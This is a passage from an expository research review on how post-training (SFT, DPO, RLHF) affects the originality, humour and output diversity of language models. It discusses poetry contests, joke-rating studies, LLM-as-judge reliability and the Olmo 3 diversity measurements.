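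Foster tested no base models, and at least one of the mistakes may have little to do with post-training. When Foster greatly raised the prize for matching on one option, the models chose that option at least 95% of the time. They should still have chosen it only half the time, since an opponent who sees the prize will avoid that option. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, 96% of people made the same choice as the models.

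### The poetry contest

A random number can be surprising without being good, so West and Potts also tested poems, which need merit as well as surprise. They asked three of the 70B models (the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full) for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each model contributed five poems per topic. In separate tasks, crowd workers on Prolific compared two poems at a time and chose the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred. Each of the twelve combinations of topic and question had 60 comparisons among 15 poems, for a total of 720 comparisons. West and Potts ranked the poems with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each poem a strength s and assumes that poem i beats poem j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

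| Contests won, out of four | Original | Pleasant | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Raters' preferences among poems were almost unrelated to originality, with an average rank correlation of −0.08, but had a modest positive correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness. If developers train on preferences like these, they reward pleasantness more than originality.

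The difference is easy to see in the poems in the paper's appendix. All five of Llama-Instruct's coffee poems contain the words "lifting fog", and three open with "Rich aroma fills the air", although a figure in the main text credits one of the five to Tulu-Full instead. All five of Llama-Instruct's sleep poems begin with "Softly". The base model's winning coffee poem, about adenosine and receptors in the brain, isn't very polished but is easy to tell apart from the others.

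Luck is an unlikely explanation for the base model's wins in all four originality contests. Each model supplied a third of the poems, so if all the poems had been equally original, the base model would have won all four contests with probability (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2%. Its failure to win any of the four pleasantness contests could easily be luck, since that would happen by chance with probability (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. Its one win in the four preference contests is also about what luck would produce. Its median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models, is stronger evidence that people liked its poems less.

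The rankings are also rough, because 60 comparisons among 15 poems give each poem only eight appearances on average. The contest rewards a model's best poem rather than its typical one. West and Potts chose this format because people usually judge artists by their best work, but it favours a model with uneven output. The base model needed only one original poem in five to win. They also kept sampling until they had enough poems of the right length, so a model's failures to write a four-line poem didn't count against it.

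"Original" here means only that a crowd worker judged one poem more original than another. The winning poem about sleep begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", in a style that was already familiar by 1820. It stands out next to five poems that begin with "Softly", but West and Potts did not check whether it resembles existing verse. Four-line poems on everyday topics also can't show whether a model can sustain an original story or develop a voice.

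The choice of prompts also complicates any such comparison. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) argues that identical prompts put one model at a disadvantage, so it gives the base model a document to continue and the aligned model an instruction. West and Potts likewise used each model's own format and sometimes reworded the instructions for the base model. Adapting the prompts is fairer than using identical ones, but some of the difference between the models' outputs could then come from the wording.

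Expert readers would provide a better test of literary originality, but no 2026 study appears to have used them to compare base and aligned models. The closest work compares AI writing with human writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts judged human passages better written than AI ones 82.7% of the time, almost 39 percentage points more often than lay readers did. After the AI models were fine-tuned on an author's books, the experts' preference for human writing fell by about 45 points. Neither result covers base models, but the gap between experts and lay readers is a good reason not to treat Prolific workers' judgments of poetry as conclusive.

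### Novelty measured against existing text

Computers can measure surprise in far more text than a panel can read. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, collected 1,389 very short stories from the base and aligned versions of two models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They measured how surprising each token was to the other family's base model. Stories from OLMo-2's aligned versions were 7 to 9% less surprising per token than those from its base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24 to 25%. Unlike the poetry contest, this measures typical output. But no people judged the stories, and surprising text isn't necessarily good.

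Simply asking a language model which story is more creative does not work reliably either. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried this with each version of the two models, and as a check they included stories with the words in random order. Both base models reliably preferred the intact story. All the aligned versions failed the check, and one aligned version of Zephyr chose the scrambled story 87% of the time. Every version passed when asked which story was "better".

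Another approach is to look for a text's phrases in existing writing. The best-known example is the Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. It is based on the share of a text's words that don't belong to any run of at least L words found on the web. Lu and colleagues calculate this share for a range of values of L and add up the results. For example, if the first six words of a ten-word sentence appear online as a run, and no other run of five or more words does, then four of the ten words count as new at L = 5 and L = 6, and the share is 0.4 each time. At L = 7 all ten words count as new, so the share is 1. The index over these three lengths is 1.8 out of a possible 3.

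Lu and colleagues measured originality with an index based on how much of a text matched passages in 900 million web documents. Professional writers and historical figures scored 66% higher than language models on average, and telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. In novel writing, the aligned versions of GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo scored an average of 30.1% lower than the originals, but only 8.9% lower when close paraphrases also counted as matches. The smaller drop, which is quoted less often, suggests that alignment mostly made the wording more conventional and had less effect on content. Lu and colleagues call the alignment RLHF, although OLMo's aligned version was trained with SFT and DPO.

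A later paper, *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. It compared the 7B version of OLMo with its aligned version, and searched the models' training text instead of the general web. The aligned model used more new five-word sequences in all three tasks. GPT-4o, as judge, also rated it higher for quality.

| Task | New five-word runs, base | New five-word runs, aligned | Quality (0 to 1), base | Quality (0 to 1), aligned |
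|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a children's story | 37% | 42% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Writing a line of poetry | 41% | 71% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Using objects in unusual ways | 52% | 56% | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Padmakumar and colleagues think the disagreement may come from which texts were searched. The tasks also differed. Lu and colleagues asked for paragraphs of fiction, while the largest gain here was for single lines of poetry, a format that closely resembles the examples used in instruction tuning. The result shows that the 30% drop doesn't always occur, but one pair of models is too little evidence that alignment generally increases originality. Both measures score each text separately, so neither detects repetition across texts.

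Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared meaning instead of exact wording. They searched the whole pretraining corpus of two small model families, SmolLM and SmolLM2, and found that instruction tuning made answers less similar to anything in it. To keep nonsense from counting as novel, they included only correct answers to mathematics and factual questions and sufficiently accurate rewrites. This is evidence against the idea that aligned models merely recite, but the study didn't cover literary work.

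A more basic objection to counting new phrases is that a new phrase isn't necessarily creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 ratings from 26 professional writers of expressions in human and AI fiction. An expression counted as creative if it was novel, made sense and suited its context. Rarer wording made a creative rating more likely, but about 91% of the ratings for the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording were still not creative. (Creative expressions were rare overall, as the writers found only 7% of the selected expressions novel.) For example, GPT-5 wrote of morning blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a new phrase that the writers thought didn't work in context. They admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", a human line made of very common word sequences.

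The Creativity Index is best understood as a measure of unusual wording, so the drop that Lu and colleagues found could include the loss of many phrases that were unusual but had no value. Saakyan and colleagues also found that the odds of being rated creative were about half as high for expressions by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human expressions. They had no base models for comparison, so this gap could come from pretraining, post-training or both.

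### Creativity tests of successive models

If each new round of post-training made models less original, scores on creativity tests might fall from one generation to the next. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave 14 aligned models two tests that psychologists use on people. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and the score is the average distance in meaning between them. In the Alternative Uses Task, the test-taker lists unusual uses of an everyday object.

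On the first test, GPT-4o scored higher than 43% of people on average, whereas an earlier study found that GPT-4 scored higher than 83% in 2023. On the second, Haase and colleagues found no significant change from GPT-4's earlier score. All 14 models beat the average person on that test, but only 3 of 1,061 responses reached the level of the top 10% of people.

The fall in GPT-4o's score wasn't part of a general decline. GPT-4.5 did better than 75% of people on the first test, and Claude 3.7 did better than 82%, slightly above Claude 3.5. Haase and colleagues tested no base models, and successive products differ in size and pretraining data as well as post-training, so changes in score between them can't isolate the effect of post-training.

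The scores also depended heavily on the prompt. Claude 3.5 did better than 78% of people when the prompt named the Divergent Association Task, but better than only 49% when it gave the same rules without the name. The test measures how much the ten words in a single list differ from each other, so a model could do very well by giving the same ten words every time.

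## Whether aligned models are less funny

A joke has to do more than surprise people. In 1972 the psychologist Jerry Suls described getting a joke as a two-step process: people notice that the punchline clashes with what the setup led them to expect, then find a way of seeing the situation in which it makes sense. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to interpret results from Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny answer to a set topic. For one topic, players had to say a line while tearing up a coupon. A popular human answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!" This makes sense once you imagine a funeral parlour giving coupons to returning customers. GPT-4.1 offered "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?", which is also unexpected, but nothing about coupons makes it fit. Raters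 gave the human line 2.00 out of 4 for funniness and GPT-4.1's 0.75.

Post-training could affect these two steps differently. If it makes unlikely words rarer, people should be able to predict more punchlines. But a base model's odd word choices often have no connection with the setup, and training that keeps a model on topic could help its punchlines fit the setup. Repetition is a separate problem, because a joke is much less funny once you have heard it.

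### Few jokes, but funny ones

The best-known evidence against chatbots' humour is that they repeat themselves. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, and over 90% of them were the same 25 jokes. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes an entry to a joke-writing contest, cites this figure as a reason to reward variety. But in a study by Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), people rated ChatGPT's jokes about as funny as jokes written by humans.

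Both results can be true. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a single joke might well enjoy it. But if the 25 jokes were equally common and made up 90% of its output, someone who asked for ten would have about an 80% chance of hearing at least one joke twice. The chance would be higher if some of the 25 were more common than others. A rater who scores each joke separately would miss this repetition. The requests also differed. Jentzsch and Kersting just asked for jokes, while Gorenz and Schwarz set tasks such as writing satirical headlines, where a stock joke is little use.

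In *Persona Generators* (2026), jokes written with ordinary prompts clustered around skeletons, atoms, a snail walking into a car dealership and a character called Old Man Hemlock. Yet a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)* found no significant difference in ratings between the barbs in human and AI roasts, even though the model kept reusing certain phrases to imitate comedians.

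### Aligned models against human players

The Oogiri study compares models with people in more detail. Sakabe and colleagues chose 200 topics from two websites where players vote on each other's answers. For each topic, they took the answers with the most votes, the fewest votes and an average number, and added answers by three aligned models. Four Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 on six qualities, including empathy (how easily the rater could relate to the answer).

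| Answer | Funniness | Novelty | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.63 | 2.62 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.32 | 2.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.28 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.23 | 1.83 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.14 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1, told to be serious | 0.98 | 1.37 | 2.02 |
| Top human answer to a different topic | 0.68 | 2.38 | 0.73 |

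The models were funnier than the weakest human answers and less funny than the average ones. The most popular human answers were a demanding standard because they had won a vote on a site full of people trying to be funny. The models date from spring 2025, and later ones may do better.

The other columns suggest that surprise isn't the main thing aligned models lack. The models scored almost as high for novelty as the average human answers, and they trailed the best answers by more on empathy than on novelty. Answers borrowed from a different topic were more novel than anything the models wrote, but raters found them the least funny. Sakabe and colleagues didn't test a base model, but even if one gave more surprising answers, they wouldn't necessarily be funnier.

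### Whether language models can judge jokes

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many recent studies ask a language model which of two jokes is funnier. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) compared nine aligned models this way. The judge model picks the funnier joke and labels what made it funny. A version of the Bradley–Terry method that West and Potts used for poems then converts these choices into ratings.

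Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, ranked the nine models almost identically. Of the 36 possible pairs of models, they put 34 in the same order and two in opposite orders. This gives a Kendall's tau of 0.889, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

This doesn't show that the judges are right about what people find funny. Ajayi and Mitra found no language model that judged humour reliably by default. Some favoured jokes by models from their own family, and others favoured longer jokes. In a check with human raters, the chosen judges agreed with people roughly as often as people agreed with each other on close pairs. That is reassuring only if people agree with each other fairly often.

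Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, found that language models agreed more often with each other than with people about which answer to a prompt was funniest. They used logs from an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which a player sees a prompt and picks the funniest of ten answer cards. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged 4,947 of these rounds twice, with the cards in a different order each time. The models picked the human player's card in 13 to 18% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. Pairs of models picked the same card in 21 to 45% of cases.

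The low match with people is partly a matter of individual taste. Each round records only one person's choice, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. However, always picking the card that was generally most popular matched the players 19% of the time, better than any of the five models. Some of the agreement between models had little to do with humour. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the third card in the list, and Grok 4 favoured the last. Four of the five models chose cards about bodies and bodily functions much more often than people did. For three models, Fettach and colleagues could predict more than a third of the choices from card topics and positions, without looking at the prompt.

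Sakabe and colleagues found similar problems when they asked their three models to rate the Oogiri answers. The correlation between model and human ratings of funniness was only 0.17 to 0.27. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers borrowed from other topics an average of 3.29 out of 4, while people gave them 0.68. Sakabe and colleagues suggest that instruction and preference tuning may make models less likely to give low marks. This is plausible and would fit Nik Khah and Bahreini's finding that aligned models were worse than base models at identifying scrambled stories as less creative. But the Oogiri study did not test this explanation by having a base model rate the answers.

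### HumorGen and its starting model

Ajayi and Mitra also used language-model judges to compare training methods, in *HumorGen* (2026). They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on jokes written by two larger models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen 2.5-32B. The larger models were given 1,200 headlines and word pairs and asked for jokes in six comic styles, such as an absurdist's or a cynic's. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the 24 jokes for each prompt, and the small model learned to imitate the top ten through SFT. Ajayi and Mitra then trained separate copies of that model further, one with DPO on pairs of high- and low-ranked jokes and the other with a variant of GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning used in the last stage of Olmo 3's training.

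Ajayi and Mitra tested the results on 400 new prompts. The table shows the ratings of these models and, for comparison, GPT-5.

| Model | Rating, Llama judge | Rating, Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1336 | 1268 |
| Qwen-7B after SFT | 1128 | 1132 |
| Qwen-7B after SFT and DPO | 1124 | 1138 |
| Qwen-7B after SFT and the GRPO variant | 1071 | 1080 |
| Qwen-7B after SFT and a comedian's jokes | 666 | 683 |
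| Qwen-7B, untuned | 643 | 703 |

On this scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a single comparison. By the Llama judge's ratings, the SFT version should beat the untuned model about 94% of the time. The difference between SFT and DPO is too small to matter, and the two judges rank them in opposite orders.

Ajayi and Mitra label their untuned model "Base Qwen-7B", but their appendix identifies it as Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained. *HumorGen* therefore measures the effect of further training an aligned model on jokes. Ajayi and Mitra write in their introduction that an "alignment tax" often leaves models safe and helpful but makes their jokes predictable and boring. Their experiment can't test this because it doesn't include a model from before alignment.

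Ajayi and Mitra's results do suggest that further training can make an aligned model a better joke writer, at least according to these judges, and that the choice of examples matters a lot. When they trained the SFT version on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, its rating fell almost to where it had started. The sample jokes nearly all take the form "Why did the ...?" Ajayi and Mitra think Eli's material works better live than on the page. Versions trained to write out their reasoning before the joke also usually scored slightly lower, and Ajayi and Mitra found that these versions tended to explain the joke instead of telling it.

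The GRPO result says little about reinforcement learning. The model wrote no new jokes during this training. It only imitated the existing 24 for each prompt, giving more weight to the better ones:

wᵢ = exp(Aᵢ) / Σ exp(Aⱼ)

Aᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which joke i's rating exceeds the average for its prompt. A joke one standard deviation above average counts about 7.4 times as much as a joke one standard deviation below, but every weight is positive, so the model learns to imitate even the worst joke a little. Ajayi and Mitra attribute the lower score to skewed ratings that mostly penalized weak jokes. A simpler explanation is that the training included weak jokes that SFT had left out. When Ajayi and Mitra replaced the ratings with evenly spaced ranks, which made the weights more equal, the score fell further.

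The test is also partly circular, because Llama 3.3 70B chose the jokes for training and then judged the results. The Qwen judge did not help choose the jokes and gave similar ratings, but it belongs to the same family as the trained model and one of its teachers. The human check was too small to settle the matter. Three master's students in computer science or AI each chose the funnier joke in 60 pairs, only five of which compared the SFT version with the untuned model.

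All three students made the same choice in 31.7% of pairs, only slightly more than the 25% that coin flips would give. Ajayi and Mitra report moderate agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), but this looks too high. If the students split two to one on the remaining pairs, any two of them agree on average 0.317 + 0.683 × ⅓ = 54% of the time. With two options, chance agreement is at least 50%, so alpha should be no more than about 0.1. Ajayi and Mitra included the Llama judge as an additional rater, but it matched individual votes only 52% of the time, so including it would lower alpha.

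Ajayi and Mitra also say the judge performed well above chance because it matched the students' majority on 35 of 60 pairs (58.3%). Coin flips would match at least that many about 12% of the time. The pairs were deliberately difficult, and the judge may be better at telling a good joke from a terrible one. But the students' votes provide almost no support for the ratings in the table.

### Learning from what people laugh at

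The preferences in *HumorGen* came from a language model. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Humor in AI*, used human preferences from *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon. They released more than 250 million ratings of over 2.2 million captions and used the ratings to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, again an already aligned model. DPO made the model's captions more varied and, according to GPT-4 judges, funnier, while SFT made them less funny.

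*HumorGen* found nearly the reverse, with all of the gain coming from SFT and none from DPO. The two studies used different SFT examples (jokes by larger language models in one, readers' captions in the other) and different preferences to build the DPO pairs. *CleanComedy* (2024) also reports lower humour scores after training on jokes filtered for offensive content. So the effect on humour seems to depend at least as much on the training material as on the method, and preference tuning doesn't always reduce variety.

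Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, found that a modest number of human preferences can greatly improve a model's judgement of captions. They formed 20 pairs of captions for each of 279 cartoons, 5,580 pairs in total. Half the pairs matched one of the ten most popular captions with one ranked about 1,000th. The other half were harder, matching a caption ranked in the thirties with one ranked just above 300th. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to pick the more popular caption in each pair, then tested it on 100 other cartoons. Five experts, including well-known cartoonists and editors, judged pairs from 50 of those 100 cartoons.

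| Judge | Correct, easier pairs | Correct, harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o with prompting only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The best expert was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest. According to one note in the paper, the tuned model beat him, but in the results it only came close. Telling the model to imagine being a particular kind of reader helped very little. The best such prompt, which cast GPT-4o as a female lawyer, raised accuracy by three percentage points.

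"Correct" here means agreeing with the magazine's voters. The model had trained on their choices, while the experts picked the caption they found funnier, so the comparison favours the model. Each ranking is based on a large number of votes, so the data reflect many more human judgements than 5,580 pairs suggests. But the result shows that GPT-4o's weak judgement wasn't a fixed limit, because a model can learn some of what makes people laugh from human preferences.

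Training a model with a good humour judge doesn't necessarily make it funnier. For a master's thesis, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (2026), Lange trained a humour judge on the same contest and used it to reward a caption writer, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Lange first trained the writer on well-rated human captions with SFT, then used standard GRPO with a reward that combined the judge's score with a measure of surprise and relevance. In 920 comparisons, people ranked a human caption against one from the SFT version and one from the GRPO version. They strongly preferred the human captions and didn't rate the GRPO captions above the SFT ones.

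Lange concludes that the reward detected a clash of ideas but not its resolution, the second of Suls's steps. One winning caption, "Pachydermatologists", makes sense only if you see the hunters in the cartoon as skin parasites. The judge preferred "I prefer it to the spray", a more generic joke about dermatology. Lange's judge was also far smaller than GPT-4o, and Zhou and colleagues did not use their better judge to train a writing model. A stronger judge might work, although a writing model can learn to exploit any judge's weaknesses.

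Results from MWAHAHA, a 2026 joke-writing contest decided by public votes, are more encouraging. Hou entered a system trained with GRPO and a joke-rating model, and reports that it reliably writes funny jokes. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* describes a top-ranked system that relied more on selection, writing many different jokes for each prompt and then using a model of audience preferences to choose one. This suggests that preference data can help with humour without narrowing the range of jokes a model writes, since the choice comes after the jokes are written.

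### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have asked people to rate the funniness of jokes from both a true base model and its aligned version. The claim that alignment makes models less funny therefore rests mainly on repetition and indirect evidence. The studies of repeated jokes also lack a base model for comparison. Jentzsch and Kersting tested only ChatGPT, so the 25 jokes it repeated might reflect how often those jokes appear online, post-training, or both. The better evidence that post-training reduces variety comes from other tasks, such as writing stories and picking random numbers. Jokes seem likely to follow the same pattern, but this is unproven.

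The evidence doesn't clearly show whether alignment makes individual jokes more or less funny. The closest comparison is perhaps West and Potts's poetry contest, in which the base model wrote the most original poems but people did not like them more. Base models might do better with jokes, which depend on surprise more than pleasant verse does. But aligned models might also have an advantage, because a joke fails if the model loses track of the setup, as a base model may.

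Researchers could test this directly by comparing the released versions of Olmo 3. They would need to give the base model a suitable prompt, such as the opening of a joke collection, and report how many of its attempts were not jokes. They would also need to check whether the good jokes already existed online, since a base model can recite old jokes too. Most importantly, some raters should see one joke from each model and others should see twenty in a row, because a model could easily be rated funnier on single jokes but less funny over twenty.

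## Which training stage narrows the output, and what the base model already contains

Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot shows how much post-training changed the output, but not which stage changed it. To identify the stage, researchers need the versions in between, which most companies don't release. An early attempt went wrong because OpenAI hadn't made clear how it trained the model being studied.

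### A mistaken diagnosis

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a researcher writing as janus tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?", the model nearly always replied that there was no one answer to the question, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When janus changed words partway through a reply, the text usually drifted back to the same ending. Asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while davinci, an older base model, chose fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

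Janus blamed RLHF for the behaviour, including in the post's original title. Dozens of people discussed it with janus over several months without questioning that assumption. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and janus added a correction. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with SFT on examples written by people and highly rated answers from models. It used RLHF for the successor, text-davinci-003.

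This did not fully rule out RLHF as a cause. If models with RLHF had written the highly rated answers used for SFT, the SFT model would have learned their patterns. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a follow-up from the same company, Conjecture, argues against this explanation. It reports that text-davinci-003 did not favour 97, and that entropy showed no consistent pattern across the base, SFT and RLHF models. A reader noted in the comments that both later models had started from code-davinci-002, not davinci, so janus had used the wrong base model for comparison.

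Another commenter found text-davinci-003 by far the more repetitive of the two at poetry, and suggested that entropy per token misses this kind of repetition. A model may word each sentence in many ways and still end every story at a wedding party, as one RLHF model reportedly did. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured diversity separately in next-token predictions and in complete outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

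Other studies have linked the loss of variety to different stages. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced variety both within and across prompts. In a later study of story writing, Peeperkorn and colleagues found that variety fell most at DPO. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, traced the loss to SFT. As their models became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, they became less likely to solve it at least once in several attempts, and reinforcement learning did not reverse this decline. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, compared 4,374 stories by three OpenAI models and found more mode collapse in each successive version of GPT-3, but such versions can differ in several ways.

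These findings are compatible if the stage that narrows the output most varies between models. That may be the case, because the studies used different models, tasks and training data.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues could compare training stages more directly because the Allen Institute trained three kinds of model from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and two other models wrote most of its SFT examples. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and its 2.2 million SFT examples come from more sources, including three GPT models. RL-Zero was trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or DPO.

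The researchers sampled sixteen answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, contested questions and stories. For Think, they removed the written-out reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity, measured by mean cosine distance, each stage removed or restored.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
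|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average of 15 tasks | none | none | −7% | 93% |
| Think, stories only | −56% | −6% | −1% | 37% |
| Instruct, stories only | −49% | −9% | −4% | 37% |
| RL-Zero, stories only | none | none | about 0 | about 100% |

On average, nearly all of Think's loss came at SFT, while Instruct also lost a good deal at DPO. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model rather than the base model. That Think model had 38% of the base model's diversity left, and training on the Instruct examples raised this to 62%, so SFT did not always reduce diversity.

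This is the study's best evidence that the data matter more than the method, but it has some gaps. The Instruct examples also taught the model to skip its reasoning and to call software functions, and retraining a model that has already lost diversity may have its own effects, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. A cleaner test would train the base model directly on each set of examples.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, came closer to such a test by varying how many sources supplied the AI-written text for fine-tuning. They found that using more varied sources preserved more of the model's range of output. This makes sense, because if two models with similar habits wrote nearly all of the examples, a model that learns to imitate them well will have a narrow range too.

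The averages also combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct route, DPO removed more diversity than SFT on six tasks, including news summaries and TruthfulQA, but SFT removed more on the other nine, including story writing, where SFT reduced diversity by 49% and DPO by only 9%. So the contrast between the two routes mostly disappears for fiction, and SFT removed the most diversity in both.

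Think and Instruct ended with similar amounts of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when a model's output narrows and how sharply, but not how much diversity remains at the end. The similar results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the two routes share their first round of SFT, many of their DPO prompts and their reinforcement learning method.

RL-Zero stayed diverse partly because it stayed much like a base model, so its 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. GPT-4.1 mini preferred its stories to the base model's about half the time, so they were no better. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero versions got 50 to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One version, trained longer on code, is a partial exception. Its success rate on the programming test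 HumanEval rose from about 2% to 67% with no loss of overall diversity, although its correct programs were more alike than the base model's few correct ones.

Stories got better and less varied at the same stage, SFT. After SFT alone, the judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, and it preferred Instruct's to the base model's 93% of the time. After later training, both figures were just over 97%. A developer who skipped SFT to avoid the narrowing would therefore probably lose most of the improvement too, though these results don't prove that better stories have to be more alike.

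### More varied words, fewer ideas

Across all 15 tasks, the mean cosine distance between answers fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. Variety in wording mostly held steady or rose, which is possible because a model can phrase one idea in many ways. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked several versions of Olmo 3 for a metaphor about time. One wrote of a river "quietly carving the depths of our lives", and another of a river "carving canyons in the silent stone of our memories". The two lines share almost no word sequences, but a reader who has seen one gets little new from the other.

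Part of the rise in wording scores may also reflect a fault in the base model. The Conjecture follow-up found that base models often fell into loops, repeating the same few sentences. This repetition lowers the count of distinct word sequences, even if the answer is nothing like the other fifteen. Training that stops the loops would raise the score without adding ideas.

Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that estimates whether a sentence in one answer implies or contradicts a sentence in another. A score above 1 means the answers contradict each other more than they agree. Stories scored 1.16 for the base model, 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, so the aligned models' stories still differed in their facts. For example, the heroine might be a sailor in one story and a baker in the next, but both inherit a lighthouse and learn to forgive their fathers. The measure is crude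 for fiction because it compares each sentence only with the one in the same position in the other story.

### How much of the loss was errors

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate these from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all the answers and among only the correct ones. If training merely removed errors, the correct answers should be as varied as before.

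On GSM8K, for instance, the mean distance among all answers fell by 0.094, from 0.172 for the base model to 0.078 for Instruct. Among correct answers it fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. Dividing the second drop by the first suggests that about 65% of the loss was real narrowing. The table gives the same calculation for all six tasks.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
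|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

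Karouzos and colleagues report shares that are mostly a little lower: 83% for IFEval, 57 to 64% for the three mathematics tasks and under 10% for HumanEval. The exception is MBPP, where they report 38% but the averages in their appendix imply about 62%. They may have averaged over different models or prompts.

The HumanEval figure is based on little data. Given sixteen attempts at each of the 164 problems, the base model solved only 14% of them at least once, so its correct programs come from at most about 23 problems. These were probably easy problems with one obvious solution, which would make the base model's correct programs look less varied than they would be on the full set.

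So removing errors explains some of the loss on every task, but on most of them it isn't the main explanation. Even in mathematics, the narrowing makes majority voting less useful. This is a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. On GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. On TruthfulQA, it made every route's final model slightly less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception being tested.

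Both routes lost 63% of diversity on stories, but stories don't have correct answers, so this method can't show how much of the lost diversity was worth keeping.

### Chat formats and hidden reasoning

Developers wrap each message to a chatbot in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's words end and the model's begin. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that these templates themselves reduce the diversity of the output.

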